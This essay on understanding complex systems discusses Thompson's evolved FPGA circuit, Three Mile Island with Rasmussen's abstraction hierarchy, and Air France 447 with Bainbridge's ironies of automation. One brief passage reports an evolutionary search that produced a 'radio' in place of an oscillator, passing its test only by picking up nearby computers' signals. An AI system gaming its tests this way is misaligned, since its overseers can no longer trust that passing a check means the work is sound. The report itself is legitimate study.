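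The puzzle is how A can start differently after a long pulse if nothing in the circuit was changing during the pulse. Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe and looked for hidden activity. Power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse. They routed internal signals to the outside one at a time. This sometimes stopped the circuit from working, but they managed to observe every loop while it still worked and saw no activity. They also used two spare cells to build a detector for extremely short pulses, and it found none.

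They then tried to reproduce the behaviour in a simulation of the whole circuit, but it never worked, even with many different delays and stray capacitances. A copy made from separate chips, with the same kind of gates and similar delays, didn't work either. The circuit's first ancestor that responded to frequency had the same logic diagram as its immediate predecessor, which did not respond. The two differed only in details such as the source of an input that a cell never used.

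So the circuit stores the length of the pulse in some physical property of the chip that the logic diagram leaves out. Thompson and Layzell ruled out several candidates, including the chip heating itself. They guessed that a stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse, but they could not confirm it.

Thompson and Layzell had more success explaining the cells that had no path to the output. These cells all lie on or next to the routes that carry signals from A to B and C, where timing is critical. They could simulate how B and C use A's oscillation, and changing the delays in that simulation did much the same harm as interfering with the cells.

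### Ruling out trouble in the long run

Each circuit had received only five seconds of testing per generation. Even a simple system with feedback can behave normally for a long time and then change suddenly, sometimes permanently, and such short tests would hardly ever reveal this. Thompson and Layzell judged such a change highly unlikely in their circuit, because all the gates return to a fixed state whenever the input goes high, so problems cannot build up in the loops from one cycle to the next.

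They could make this argument without knowing how the circuit stores the length of a pulse, though not knowing this weakens it a little, because the reset applies to the gates and not to whatever stores the length. But a single long pulse was enough to reverse the output after a series of short ones, which suggests that the store retains little from earlier pulses. The argument also assumes that a tone keeps arriving, since a low input leaves the loops free to oscillate, and it doesn't cover how the chip will change as it ages. Within those limits, a partial explanation was enough, because it covered the part of the circuit where the trouble would have arisen.

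### Woodward: explaining by intervening

The philosopher James Woodward has a theory of explanation that suits this way of working. In his view, to explain an outcome is to show how it would change under interventions, which are changes made to one part of a system while the rest is left alone. Such changes can show counterfactual dependence, meaning that one thing would have been different if another had been different. This relation must hold over some range of interventions, but not necessarily all of them. For example, a spring stretches in proportion to the weight on it until it is overloaded, so the weight explains the spring's length below that point.

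Thompson's temperature measurements provide an explanation of this sort. The output for the 10 kHz tone flickered on the hot chip because heat raises the frequency above which the output is steady. That frequency was 4.5 kHz at 31°C, but at 43°C it had risen past 10 kHz. Someone who knows this can say that a cooler chip or a high enough tone would have prevented the flicker, and that cooling the chip too far would cause trouble with the 1 kHz tone instead, even without knowing how the circuit keeps time.

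The measurements cover only three temperatures, so they don't show what would happen at 60°C. Heat also changes the resistance, capacitance and delay of every component at once, so the experiment shows that temperature matters but not which components are responsible. Clamping a cell is closer to an intervention in Woodward's sense, but it is still hard to do without disturbing the rest of the circuit when cells influence each other outside the wires. When Thompson and Layzell broke the circuit by probing a signal, they learned little except that the circuit was sensitive at that point.

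*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* proposes a related measure, which is that people understand a phenomenon better, other things being equal, if they can correctly predict it in a wider range of circumstances. It adds that in science people must also be able to communicate their understanding as an explanation. Measured by prediction, Thompson understood his circuit's response to temperature fairly well across about 20 degrees, but understood its response to being moved much less well. He suspected that a move would do harm but could not have predicted the 7%.

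### Did Thompson understand his circuit?

Alison Hills, another philosopher, thinks that understanding why something is so takes more than knowing the reason. One must also be able to use the connection between the reason and the outcome, which involves several abilities:

- following an explanation that somebody else gives;
- explaining the matter in one's own words;
- working out the outcome from the reason, and the reason from the outcome;
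- doing the same in similar cases, where the reason and the outcome are slightly different.

Thompson had all of these abilities for some questions about the circuit. He could explain why interfering with an apparently unconnected cell made the output unreliable, and could extend that explanation to other changes in the delays. But he had none of these abilities for the question of why part A starts differently after a long pulse. He could not predict from another chip's layout whether the circuit would run on it, or explain afterwards what was different about a region where it ran badly.

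Like some other philosophers, Kareem Khalifa thinks that understanding is just knowledge of causes or explanations. He argues in *EMU Defended* that understanding why something happens is, at least as a first approximation, knowing that something else correctly explains it. He thinks abilities, such as using a controlled experiment to tell a correct explanation from an incorrect one, matter only because people need them to gain this knowledge. He is replying to Mark Newman, who imagines someone who has memorised that a difference in air pressure explains how an aeroplane flies but can't explain how a hang-glider does. For Khalifa, someone who can also explain the hang-glider just knows more explanations, or knows in more detail how the pressure keeps the wing up.

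On this view, Thompson knew a correct but incomplete explanation of the output. The length of the pulse affects how A starts, and B and C turn that into a high or low voltage. He would have understood the circuit better if he had known what connects the pulse to A. Khalifa would say Thompson lacked knowledge, while Hills would point to the abilities he lacked. We can't use this case to decide between them, since he lacked the abilities because he lacked the knowledge. They would disagree more about a student who had memorised Thompson and Layzell's findings but could not apply them to a circuit with different delays. Hills would say the student doesn't yet understand, and Khalifa would say the student knows less about the explanation than Thompson and Layzell do.

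Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, agrees that understanding why something happens requires a correct explanation, but adds that one must grasp that explanation. In *Grasp and Scientific Understanding* (2024), he argues that grasping a property is roughly being able to recognise instances of it. His wider theory of explanation also requires an account of how causes produce the outcome, not just a dependence between two things. His standard is therefore the strictest for Thompson, who could recognise an oscillating loop or a gate stuck at 0 but not whatever stores the length of a pulse. Even if the guess about a stray capacitance is right, Thompson could not have pointed to it on the chip. By this standard, he understood how the circuit produces a steady output but not how it measures time, which is the difficult part of its task.

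Woodward's less demanding standard seems right for someone who only needs to keep the chip within tested conditions. Anyone who has to make decisions about untested conditions, such as a much hotter room or a new model of chip, needs understanding closer to what Strevens requires.

### Repeating the experiment

Xilinx, the manufacturer, stopped making the chip soon after the experiment, and makers of later chips kept their configuration formats secret. Work of this kind became practical again when outsiders decoded the format of a cheap modern chip, the Lattice iCE40. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, used it to evolve a simpler circuit, an oscillator meant to produce pulses at a set rate. When they loaded the oscillator into three other chips of the same model, two gave no output and the third ran at a completely different frequency.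 Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency enormously until the output stopped, but the circuit recovered when the chip cooled.

These effects were much larger than Thompson's 7%, but the task and the chips were different, and he had moved his circuit within one chip. Unclocked circuits designed by people also vary from chip to chip. A simple oscillator that Whitley and colleagues laid out by hand ran at 9.4 to 9.9 million cycles a second across four chips.

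A year later, *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reported a replication of Thompson's experiment that evolved a tone discriminator on the iCE40, so his result was not peculiar to one discontinued product. *Evolution in Materio* describes a looser version that used a physical material instead of a logic chip, with tones of 100 Hz and 5 kHz. Some attempts failed, but at least one worked. Neither success explains how the original circuit stores the length of a pulse, since a new search may find a different method.

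Another experiment shows that the relevant physics can lie well outside the circuit. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI Finds A Way* how Bird and Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator but got a radio, which picked up signals from nearby computers and amplified them. It passed the test, but it could not oscillate by itself, so it would have failed away from those computers.

### Without separate functions or a designer's reasons

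Engineers usually make a complex system understandable before they build it. As Thompson points out, they divide it into parts that people can understand one at a time, restrict how the parts interact, and repeat this at higher levels. Someone who inherits the system can then break down its behaviour by what each part contributes. Such a breakdown is called a functional decomposition, and Thompson and Layzell warned that an evolved system may not have one. People may then be unable to say what each part does, but they can still study how the state of the whole system changes over time and answer precise questions about it, such as whether its behaviour will change in the long run.

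Thompson's circuit is an intermediate case. Part C has a recognisable job, which is mostly to hold the output steady. But it also interacts with A and B just after each pulse, and some cells matter only because they affect the timing of signals passing through or near them. Replacing such a cell with a logically identical one could disrupt the circuit, even though the diagram would show no mistake.

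The lack of a design rationale is more complete. The search tested about 250,000 circuits and discarded nearly all of them, so there were plenty of rejected alternatives, but the only ground for rejecting them was a lower score. Records of earlier generations can show when a feature appeared and whether the score rose with it. They can't show what the feature is for, if it is for anything. (Some theories of artifact function would give it one anyway.)

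In Harter's compressor control, a timer that seems useless in July may be there because he was thinking of January. But nobody was planning for other conditions when the search kept a cell in Thompson's circuit. If clamping the cell does no harm under any of the conditions the circuit will face, someone simplifying the circuit doesn't need to worry that the cell has a forgotten purpose. For the same reason, nobody has provided for conditions that the tests left out, and the circuit will cope with them only by luck.

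One remedy, which Thompson proposed, is to evolve circuits on about ten chips at once, taken from different batches and run at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that only designs that worked on all of them would score well. Engineers could then change a circuit and test it again instead of having to know which changes are safe. People who use a training method that a program found by search can do the same, but the quality of the results depends on the range of conditions they test.

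The other remedy is to restrict the search to designs that people know how to analyse. *Self-Organising Digital Circuits* (2026) does this with a neural network that configures circuits. The gates settle into ordinary Boolean logic, so engineers can still verify the result formally, but such a search cannot exploit the physical effects that Thompson's circuit relied on. Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that his 32 cells used much less silicon than a human designer would have needed, though he admitted that a genius might prove him wrong.

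## Levels of describing a plant: Three Mile Island

Thompson could spend weeks heating, moving and probing his circuit, but the operators of a power station may have minutes to decide what to do, and they see most of the plant only through instruments. When Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania malfunctioned early on 28 March 1979, its operators misjudged its condition for more than two hours, even though engineers knew what the plant was for, had designed all its parts and understood its physics.

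### The first hours of the accident

Pumps drove water around a closed loop through the reactor, which heated it. High pressure kept this water from boiling. The hot water passed its heat to a separate supply of water, which turned to steam and drove a turbine. A tall tank called the pressurizer controlled the pressure in the loop. It held water with a cushion of steam above it. If the pressure rose too high, a relief valve at the top of the pressurizer opened and let steam out to a drain tank.

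At about four in the morning, the pumps that supplied the separate water stopped. The turbine shut down, pressure in the loop rose, and within seconds the relief valve opened and the reactor shut down automatically. Radioactive decay kept heating the fuel, so it still needed cooling. The pressure soon fell, and the valve should have closed, but it stuck open. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the valve's indicator light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. The operators believed the valve was shut.

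Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began forcing about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute into the loop. The reactor vessel had no gauge for its water level, so the operators judged how much water the loop contained by the level in the pressurizer, which was rising. They had learned in training not to let the pressurizer fill up, because the pressure is hard to control without the cushion of steam. A few minutes later, they turned off one emergency pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

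In fact, the loop was losing water. As steam escaped from the top of the pressurizer, water moved up into it from the rest of the loop. When the pressure fell far enough, water elsewhere in the loop began to boil, and the steam pushed more water into the pressurizer. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons, over a third of the loop's capacity, escaped through the relief valve and through a pipe the operators were using to drain what they took to be excess water.

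Other instruments gave signs of the open valve. The pipe beyond it reached 285°F (141°C), but the operators discounted this because the valve had leaked slightly before the accident and the pipe often ran hot. Pressure in the drain tank rose until a safety disc burst, but the tank's gauges were behind the main control panels. At 6:22, someone closed a backup valve in the same pipe, which stopped the leak. By then the upper part of the core was above the water, and about half of the core eventually melted.

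Other investigators blamed operator error. The President's Commission agreed that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but argued that this error did not explain the accident's fundamental causes. It found, among other things, that the operators' training had left them unprepared.

*Coping with complexity* (Rasmussen and Lind, 1981) doesn't discuss the accident, but it describes a habit that fits the operators' mistake. Skilled operators notice which readings usually go together, and use one or two convenient ones as signs of what is happening inside the plant. This works well in familiar conditions but can be disastrous when a fault changes how the plant behaves. A high level in the pressurizer normally meant that the loop was full, but that stopped being true once the valve stuck open and the water began to boil.

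### Five levels of one plant

Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at the Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, wanted to help operators when no practised skill or rule fits and they must reason from a mental model of the plant. His abstraction hierarchy describes the same system at five levels, from its purpose down to its physical form.

| Level | What it describes | Examples from Three Mile Island |
|---|---|---|
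| Functional purpose | What the system is for and which limits it must respect | Generating electricity; keeping radioactive material inside |
| Abstract function | Flows of mass, energy and information | Water entering and leaving the loop; heat from the fuel and heat leaving the loop |
| Generalised function | Standard processes, whatever equipment performs them | Cooling; pressure control; emergency water supply |
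| Physical function | How particular pieces of equipment work and what state they are in | The relief valve, stuck open; an emergency pump, running at reduced flow |
| Physical form | Appearance, materials and location | The valve's place on top of the pressurizer; the layout of the pipes |

Rasmussen and Lind treat the level of abstraction as separate from the size of the part being described, because a site map covers the whole plant but is purely physical, while someone can describe a single pump abstractly as a source of mass. In practice, however, people thinking about purposes usually consider the whole plant, and people thinking about physical details usually consider single components.

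Means-ends links connect adjacent levels. From any level, someone can look one level up to find out why an item is there and one level down to find out how it works. The relief valve is there to control pressure, which protects the loop. The loop has to stay intact to hold its water, and the water carries heat away from the fuel so that radioactive material stays inside. In the other direction, the plant keeps up its mass of water partly through an emergency supply. That supply uses pumps, which have a certain construction and location.

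An item can be linked to several others. The relief valve is part of pressure control, but when it stuck open it also let water and energy out of the loop. Vicente and Rasmussen (1990), in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, point out that the effects of faults spread up the hierarchy in this way, while the reasons for a proper state come down from the purpose. The hierarchy thus adds levels between purpose and physical structure, connecting the two sides of what Kroes and Meijers called the dual nature of artifacts.

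These links cover only part of the design rationale. They show that a valve is there to control pressure, but not why the designers chose that type of valve. Rasmussen and Goodstein (1987) say in *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-Risk Industrial Systems* that manuals usually explain how equipment works, but the reasons behind design choices seldom reach the operators. Those reasons often exist only as a company's usual practice or a designer's preference, and the person who knew them may have changed jobs by the time an operator asks. Operators of a small plant can learn the reason for most functions by seeing them used, but a large plant has some functions for events that operators may never see, and the reasons for those are much less clear.

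Rasmussen and Goodstein think this matters most when operators consider overriding automatic protection, as the operators at Three Mile Island did when they cut the emergency water. The operators could have judged whether that was safe without knowing which valve had stuck. Rasmussen and Goodstein recommend that operators first consider the consequences for safety and production, then look for other equipment that could do the job, and generally leave the search for the broken part until last. An operator who was unsure whether the core had enough water could have kept the pumps running and looked for the valve later.

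### Finding the leak with a balance

At the level of abstract function, a simple equation describes the water in the loop. If *M* is its mass and *W* is a rate of flow, then

d*M*/d*t* = *W*in − *W*out

In 100 minutes, 32,000 gallons of water escaped, an average of 320 gallons a minute. Whenever the emergency pump supplied less than 100 gallons a minute, it replaced less than a third of the average loss.

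The operators could not have done this sum at the time, because nobody was measuring the flow through the relief valve. But they could have compared the flows they knew about with the level in the pressurizer. After they reduced the supply and drained water from the loop, the level should have dropped noticeably, but it stayed high. This meant that there was a flow they didn't know about or that the level was no longer a good measure of the water in the loop, and in fact both were true.

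Including the drain tank in the balance would have helped to decide between these possibilities. Water and heat were collecting in the tank, and the relief valve was their obvious route from the loop. An energy balance would have supported the same conclusion, since the escaping steam carried away heat that was not leaving through the steam generators.

A balance could also have misled the operators. If a computer had calculated *M* from the level in the pressurizer, it would have shown a full loop. The level is a good measure of the water only while the rest of the loop contains no steam. To check that, an operator must compare the pressure and temperature with steam tables, which list the conditions under which water boils. Rasmussen and Goodstein place steam tables at the level of generalised function, so the balance would have been reliable only when combined with knowledge from the level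 below it. After the accident, American regulators required plants like this one to have a meter showing how close the water was to boiling and a more direct indication of whether the relief valve was open.

### From operators' reasoning to new displays

Rasmussen based his levels on how people deal with technical systems. Rasmussen and Lind's *A Model of Human Decision Making in Complex Systems* (1982) drew on incident reports, control-room observations and recordings of operators talking through their decisions. The recordings revealed little about the operators' mental processes, but they contained typical statements of what the operators knew at each stage. The wider framework grew out of years of studies in process plants, electronic maintenance workshops, libraries, hospitals and manufacturing companies (Rasmussen, Pejtersen and Schmidt, *Taxonomy for Cognitive Work Analysis*, 1990).

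*Work Domain Analysis* (Naikar, Hopcroft and Moylan, 2005) traces the hierarchy to studies from the 1970s in which experienced workers spontaneously changed how they thought about a system to suit the task. In later studies, researchers plotted what people said on a grid, with level of abstraction on one axis and size of part on the other. People took different routes through the grid, even on the same task, and all the routes fitted on it. This is useful for designing displays, but it is weak evidence that people think in exactly these five levels, because a large enough grid would fit almost any line of thought.

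Rasmussen and Kim Vicente turned the hierarchy into a method for designing displays. Traditional control rooms gave each sensor its own indicator. To show how awkward this is, Vicente and Rasmussen imagine tying a shoe with robot arms while looking only at 15 dials showing the three-dimensional positions of the laces, the arms and the shoe. Van Paassen, Borst and colleagues (2018) write in *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* that control rooms typically had all the data operators needed, but not in a form that made relations such as mass and energy balances easy to see.

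Vicente and Rasmussen called their method ecological interface design. The designer uses the hierarchy to decide what to show, draws the relations as shapes that people can take in at a glance, and lets operators act directly on the display where possible. They illustrated it with DURESS, a computer simulation of two water reservoirs. An operator uses six valves, two pumps and two heaters to keep the reservoirs at 40°C and 20°C while supplying as much water as customers demand. The controls respond with a delay. Either of two supply lines can feed either reservoir, so a change meant for one reservoir can affect the other.

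A conventional display for DURESS shows a diagram of the equipment with its settings, water levels and temperatures. The ecological display adds the flow rates and the balances. For each reservoir, a bar at the top shows the inflow and a bar at the bottom shows the outflow. A line joins the ends of the bars, and its slope shows how fast the volume should be changing. If the line is vertical but the water level is dropping, water must be leaving by some unmeasured route.

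A similar figure shows the energy balance, and a third connects energy, volume and temperature. If a reservoir's temperature changes unexpectedly, the operator first checks a diagonal line whose slope depends on the volume. If the line has moved, the operator looks at the water flows. If it hasn't, the operator looks at the energy flows and can see whether the incoming water, the heater or the outflow is responsible.

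### What the DURESS experiments found

Vicente (1991), in *Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design*, compared the two displays using novices and people with theoretical expertise in the physics of heat and flowing water. Participants watched normal operation, faults and random behaviour, then diagnosed what had happened and recalled the state of the system. Vicente concluded that the ecological display can better support this kind of problem-solving because it more closely matches a theoretical expert's mental model. If this explanation is right, people without such a model may gain less from the display.

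The ecological display also provided more information than the conventional one, so the comparison cannot show how much of the benefit came from organising it by levels. A third display with the same flow rates and totals as plain numbers would have helped to separate the effect of the extra information from that of its organisation.

Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente later ran a much longer study, reported in three papers between 1996 and 1998. Six people, three with each display, operated a version of DURESS almost every weekday for about six months. The researchers introduced faults in some sessions. On normal runs, the two groups took about the same time on average, but even after months of practice, people with the conventional display occasionally took twice as long as usual. The group with the ecological display generally diagnosed faults more accurately.

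The ecological display did not help everyone. People who thought about what it showed could develop a well-organised understanding of the process, but those who learned only to respond to its surface features could end up with shallow knowledge and perform poorly. Each group had only three people, so individual differences could account for much of the result. It is still a useful warning, because a shape that makes a balance easy to see also lets people follow the shape without thinking about the balance. Vicente and Rasmussen had already accepted that operators of real systems would need instruction as well as a good display, especially for faults they had never encountered.

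Designers have since tried the method in fields including medicine and aviation. *Beyond Ecological Interface Design*, a 2014 review, reports that many of these attempts led to concerns about usability and misconceptions about the method.

### Are there really five levels?

Morten Lind, Rasmussen's co-author on the early papers, became a critic of the hierarchy. In *Making Sense of the Abstraction Hierarchy in the Power Plant Domain* (2003), he argues that its levels and the relations between them are vaguely defined. He wants analysts to work out which levels a given system needs rather than assume a fixed number. He also warns that sharper definitions will inevitably reduce the range of systems the hierarchy can describe.

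Control systems illustrate the vagueness. Rasmussen and Lind's 1981 paper lists the objectives of control systems under functional purpose, flows of information under abstract function and control loops under generalised function. The signal to close the relief valve could reasonably go on either of the lower two of these levels, or with the valve's electrical equipment on the level below. In *Means and ends of control*, Lind argues that built-in controls are a deep problem for all analysis by means and ends, not just Rasmussen's version.

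Rasmussen and Vicente disagreed about the number of levels. Naikar and colleagues report that Rasmussen once thought the five levels might apply only to plants governed by thermodynamics, but later became convinced that they were necessary and sufficient in general. Vicente saw no reason to expect the same five to suit every system. Some analysts have used three or four levels.

Naikar and colleagues suggest finding the levels by asking people how and why they do things, then grouping the answers by type of concept. In a home, for example, a pot and a stove are physical objects, cooking is a function, and saving time is a priority. Boiling pasta is an instance of cooking, so it doesn't belong on a level of its own. They also allow analysts to leave out a level they don't need.

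This answers the complaint about a fixed number of levels better than the complaint about vagueness. Naikar and colleagues themselves found that analysts define the levels differently, and could not tell whether this was because the systems differed or because the definitions were unclear. An operator looking for a leak can work with four levels or five, as long as one includes the balance of water. Unclear definitions are a more serious problem for engineers who want to check each other's descriptions.

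David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, proposed only three levels for systems that process information. In his book *Vision* (1982), the first level covers what a system computes and why, the second covers how it represents information and the procedure it uses to transform it, and the third covers the physical machinery. One of his examples is a cash register, which adds up prices. Addition is appropriate partly because the order in which a customer presents the goods shouldn't affect the bill. The register can represent numbers in decimal or binary, and it can be built from gears or transistors.

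Like Rasmussen, Marr describes one system in several ways and recognises that different machinery can do the same job. But his top level covers both what the system does and why, and he has no level for balances of mass and energy. Information isn't conserved in the same way, since a computer can copy a number without using up the original.

### Systems without a known balance

Vicente and Rasmussen expected their displays to help with faults that designers had not foreseen, because mass and energy are conserved whatever breaks. They argued that designers can work out by analysis what information a display should contain, and need experiments only to find the best way to show it. But they admitted that a fault could change a system's structure so that a property missing from the display becomes important. In their shoe-tying example, the dials don't show the tension in a lace, which an operator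 would want to know if the lace broke.

The middle levels are harder to fill in for other kinds of system. Surfing Complexity's *Up and down the abstraction hierarchy* (2022) applies the hierarchy to software services and observes that standard monitoring tools are not enough, because someone has to build a model of the particular system's purpose and abstract functions. Programmers can define some balances themselves. In a payroll program, for example, the individual payments should add up to the amount that leaves the employer's account. If they don't, the program, the records or the rule itself could be wrong, whereas in a reactor a mismatch can only mean that somebody has missed a flow or misread a quantity.

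Rasmussen later relabelled abstract function as "values and priority measures" so that the hierarchy would suit a wider range of systems. In Naikar and colleagues' example of a home, this level includes keeping chores below a certain number of hours a week. Such a priority helps explain why people do things, but it isn't a law that still holds when something goes wrong.

Thompson's circuit has a known purpose and layout, and it conserves energy. But Thompson and Layzell measured its power consumption without learning how it stores the length of a pulse. Engineers can likewise account for the electricity and every multiplication in a trained neural network without knowing a general law that connects these to whether an answer is right. They could still describe the network at five levels, but the middle levels would give an operator little help with an unforeseen fault unless the engineers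 found relations that still hold when the network fails.

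## Taking over when automation stops: Air France 447

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The autopilot had disconnected 4 minutes and 23 seconds earlier, so the pilots had much less time to understand the problem than the operators at Three Mile Island, who misjudged their plant for more than two hours. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French investigation agency BEA, reconstructs the accident using the flight recorders, which searchers recovered from the seabed 23 months after the crash.

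Researchers who study such accidents often ask how much situation awareness the crew had. Mica Endsley, an American engineer, divides it into three levels: perceiving the current state of a system, comprehending what it means, and projecting what comes next. For example, a driver may see brake lights ahead, realise that the car in front is stopping, and foresee that there won't be enough room to stop behind it.

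### From the autopilot's disconnection to the stall warning

At about two in the morning, the captain left the cockpit to rest. The copilot in the right seat was flying, and a more experienced copilot in the left seat was monitoring. The aircraft was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet among storm clouds. It measured its airspeed with Pitot probes, small tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. Shortly after 2:10, ice crystals probably blocked the probes, and the speed on the left display fell from about 275 knots (510 km/h) to 60 knots.

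At 2:10:05, the autopilot disconnected with a loud alarm, and the automatic thrust control disconnected soon after. The pilots could perceive the alarm and a roll to the right, which reached 8.4 degrees in two seconds. They had to comprehend that the speed readings were wrong but the aircraft was still flying normally, and to project that it needed only gentle corrections. In a simulation for the investigation, when nobody touched the controls, the aircraft gradually rolled left but its height hardly changed. The pilots got no message that the speed readings disagreed, only messages about the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust.

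The flying pilot took over at once. He moved his sidestick rapidly from side to side, almost to its limits, and pulled the nose up to 11 degrees, compared with about 2.5 degrees in cruise. BEA suggests several possible reasons, including surprise, his earlier wish to climb out of the clouds, and a false reading that the plane had lost about 300 feet.

At 2:10:16, the monitoring pilot correctly said "we've lost the speeds". He also mentioned that the flight computers had switched from "normal law" to "alternate law". These laws are rules for turning a pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. If the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, becomes too large, the wing stalls, meaning that the air stops flowing smoothly over it and it loses lift. Under normal law, the computers limit this angle, so an A330 cannot stall even if the pilot pulls the stick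 all the way back. Under alternate law it can stall, and the pilots have to rely on a warning. In cruise, the angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the one that triggers this warning.

The pilots now needed to project what the climb would do to their speed. If the engines' thrust exactly balances the drag, an aircraft's speed *v* and height *h* are related by

*v*²/2 + *gh* = constant

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At about 240 metres a second, climbing 2,000 feet (610 metres) costs about 26 metres a second, or 11% of the speed. The displayed speed actually fell by about 50 knots, or 18%, partly because the engines were producing too little thrust and partly because the reading also falls as the air gets thinner. A pilot could have foreseen a large loss without any speed reading, because the altimeters were still accurate to within a few hundred feet.

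The monitoring pilot noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend. The flying pilot lowered the nose, but not enough to stop climbing. The monitoring pilot then went back to working out what had failed, perhaps because he thought the correction was sufficient. The speed on the left display had been wrong for only 29 seconds and was valid again by 2:10:36.

### From the stall warning to the impact

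At 2:10:51, a synthetic voice began repeating "stall" and continued for 54 seconds. The aircraft also began to shake. The pilots had to comprehend that the angle of attack was too large, and to project that they would lose control unless they lowered the nose. Instead, the flying pilot selected full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then began to fall.

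Neither copilot mentioned the warning, and the investigators could not establish whether they had recognised it. The flying pilot may have thought the aircraft was going too fast. He later said "I have the impression we have speed" and reduced the thrust to idle. He had been trained to associate shaking with excessive speed as well as stalling, but on an A330 this kind of shaking occurs only near a stall. He may also have been following the flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show a pilot where to point the nose. The bars had disappeared when the speed readings failed, but they came back by themselves and indicated nose-up.

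The captain returned at about 2:11:42. The aircraft was falling at 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still raised and an angle of attack of more than 40 degrees. Within seconds the stall warning stopped, although the stall was getting worse. The warning cannot sound without a valid angle-of-attack reading, and the computers reject these readings when all the measured speeds are below 60 knots, because the sensors need enough airflow to work properly.

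This made the warning misleading. When the flying pilot correctly pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he reacted by pulling up, and the warning stopped. Someone who perceived all this accurately but didn't know about the 60-knot rule could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion. BEA found that the manuals did not explain how the warning worked.

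By this stage, knowing about the rule might not have been enough. The investigators thought that only a very determined crew with a good understanding of the situation could perhaps have recovered. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, still falling at almost 11,000 feet a minute.

### Skills, rules and reasoning

Jens Rasmussen, who devised the abstraction hierarchy, also distinguished three kinds of behaviour. In skill-based behaviour, people respond with practised movements that need little conscious thought, as when a pilot keeps the wings level. In rule-based behaviour, they recognise a type of situation and apply a rule or procedure they have learned for it. In knowledge-based behaviour, they reason from a mental model because no practised skill or rule fits. The hierarchy was meant to support this kind of reasoning.

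Knowledge-based reasoning is slower than using skills or rules because a person has to form an explanation, work out what follows from it and choose an action. In an emergency, they may also have to abandon the explanation they already have. Designers and trainers prepare skills and rules for the failures they expect, so the failures that require reasoning are mostly unfamiliar. If the system is also moving away from a safe state, there is little time to reason. When the automation stops, a pilot has to do this reasoning while flying the aircraft by hand.

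Airbus had a procedure for the loss of airspeed readings. Pilots had to memorise its first steps, which were meant to keep the aircraft safe while they looked up the exact pitch and thrust for level flight. The procedure also included switching off the flight director. The crew of flight 447 recognised that they had lost the speed readings but never called for this procedure.

All three pilots had practised a loss of airspeed in a simulator during the previous training season. But the exercise was set shortly after take-off and, according to some Air France pilots, produced no failure messages. Flight 447 lost its airspeed readings at night in cruise, and the screen filled with messages. The pilots knew a suitable procedure but didn't connect it with what they were seeing. In 17 similar events that the investigators compared, crews also rarely used the procedure, and many who heard the stall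 warning thought it was inconsistent with the situation.

A pilot who knows that the speed readings have failed therefore also needs to know what to do about it. More reasoning might have helped, but the crew would also have gained time if they had practised the procedure until they carried it out automatically when the speed readings were lost.

### Bainbridge's ironies

More than 25 years earlier, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people may be badly prepared to take over from machines. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the parts they can't work out how to automate. The operator then has to monitor the automation and take over when something goes wrong. These are often the hardest cases, and the automation has taken away the everyday practice that would help with them.

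Manual skills get worse without use. Experienced operators can bring an industrial process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, whereas inexperienced ones make it swing above and below the target. An experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may become inexperienced again. After taking over, they may not be able to tell whether a fault or their own clumsy control caused a strange response. On flight 447, a gust caused the aircraft's first roll, but the flying pilot's inputs caused the swings that followed. In the previous six months he had flown 368 hours but made only 18 take-offs and 16 landings.

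Knowledge also fades if people don't use it. Bainbridge argues that operators who learn about a process in a classroom, without practical exercises, will not understand or remember much of it. Air France's manual had 38 pages on the physics of high-altitude flight, with real examples, yet neither copilot foresaw how quickly the climb would slow the plane.

People who take over also need an up-to-date picture of the process, which takes time to build. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one. The captain of flight 447 had less than three minutes, and he had missed the events that would have explained what he saw.

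Monitoring is also hard. Even highly motivated people cannot keep watching closely for a rare event beyond about half an hour, so designers add alarms, but then someone has to notice if the alarms fail. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can and uses more information, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. At best, the operator can judge whether its decisions seem acceptable.

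Shutting the process down avoids many of these problems, but nobody can shut down an aircraft in flight. For such systems, Bainbridge suggests that operators use thoroughly practised manual responses to gain time. She also recommends regular manual control or simulator practice that includes general strategies, because nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

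Her paper reviews other people's research and reports no new experiment, but it describes much of what happened on flight 447. One difference is that the two copilots had never trained in flying by hand at high altitude, so they had probably never learned the skill, rather than lost it.

Lack of practice also doesn't fully explain the crash, since other crews survived similar failures. In one case, both pilots pulled the nose up when the autopilot disconnected, one of them as far as the stick would go. Their first reaction was as poor as that of the flight 447 crew, but unlike that crew, they responded to stall warnings by pushing the nose down hard, and their height varied by less than 600 feet in four minutes.

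### Experiments on taking over

An accident cannot show how much relying on automation impairs people's ability to take over, because there is no comparable crew that had been flying by hand. Experiments can make this comparison if they measure situation awareness separately from performance.

A common way to measure situation awareness is to freeze a simulation without notice, hide the displays and ask questions about all three levels. A researcher might ask a pilot for the current altitude, whether the aircraft is where it should be, and whether it will soon come too close to another one. The researcher can then check the answers against the simulation. Endsley's *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* reports two studies in which the interruptions did not seem to disturb normal performance. But the method can miss information that people normally look up on a display instead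 of remembering.

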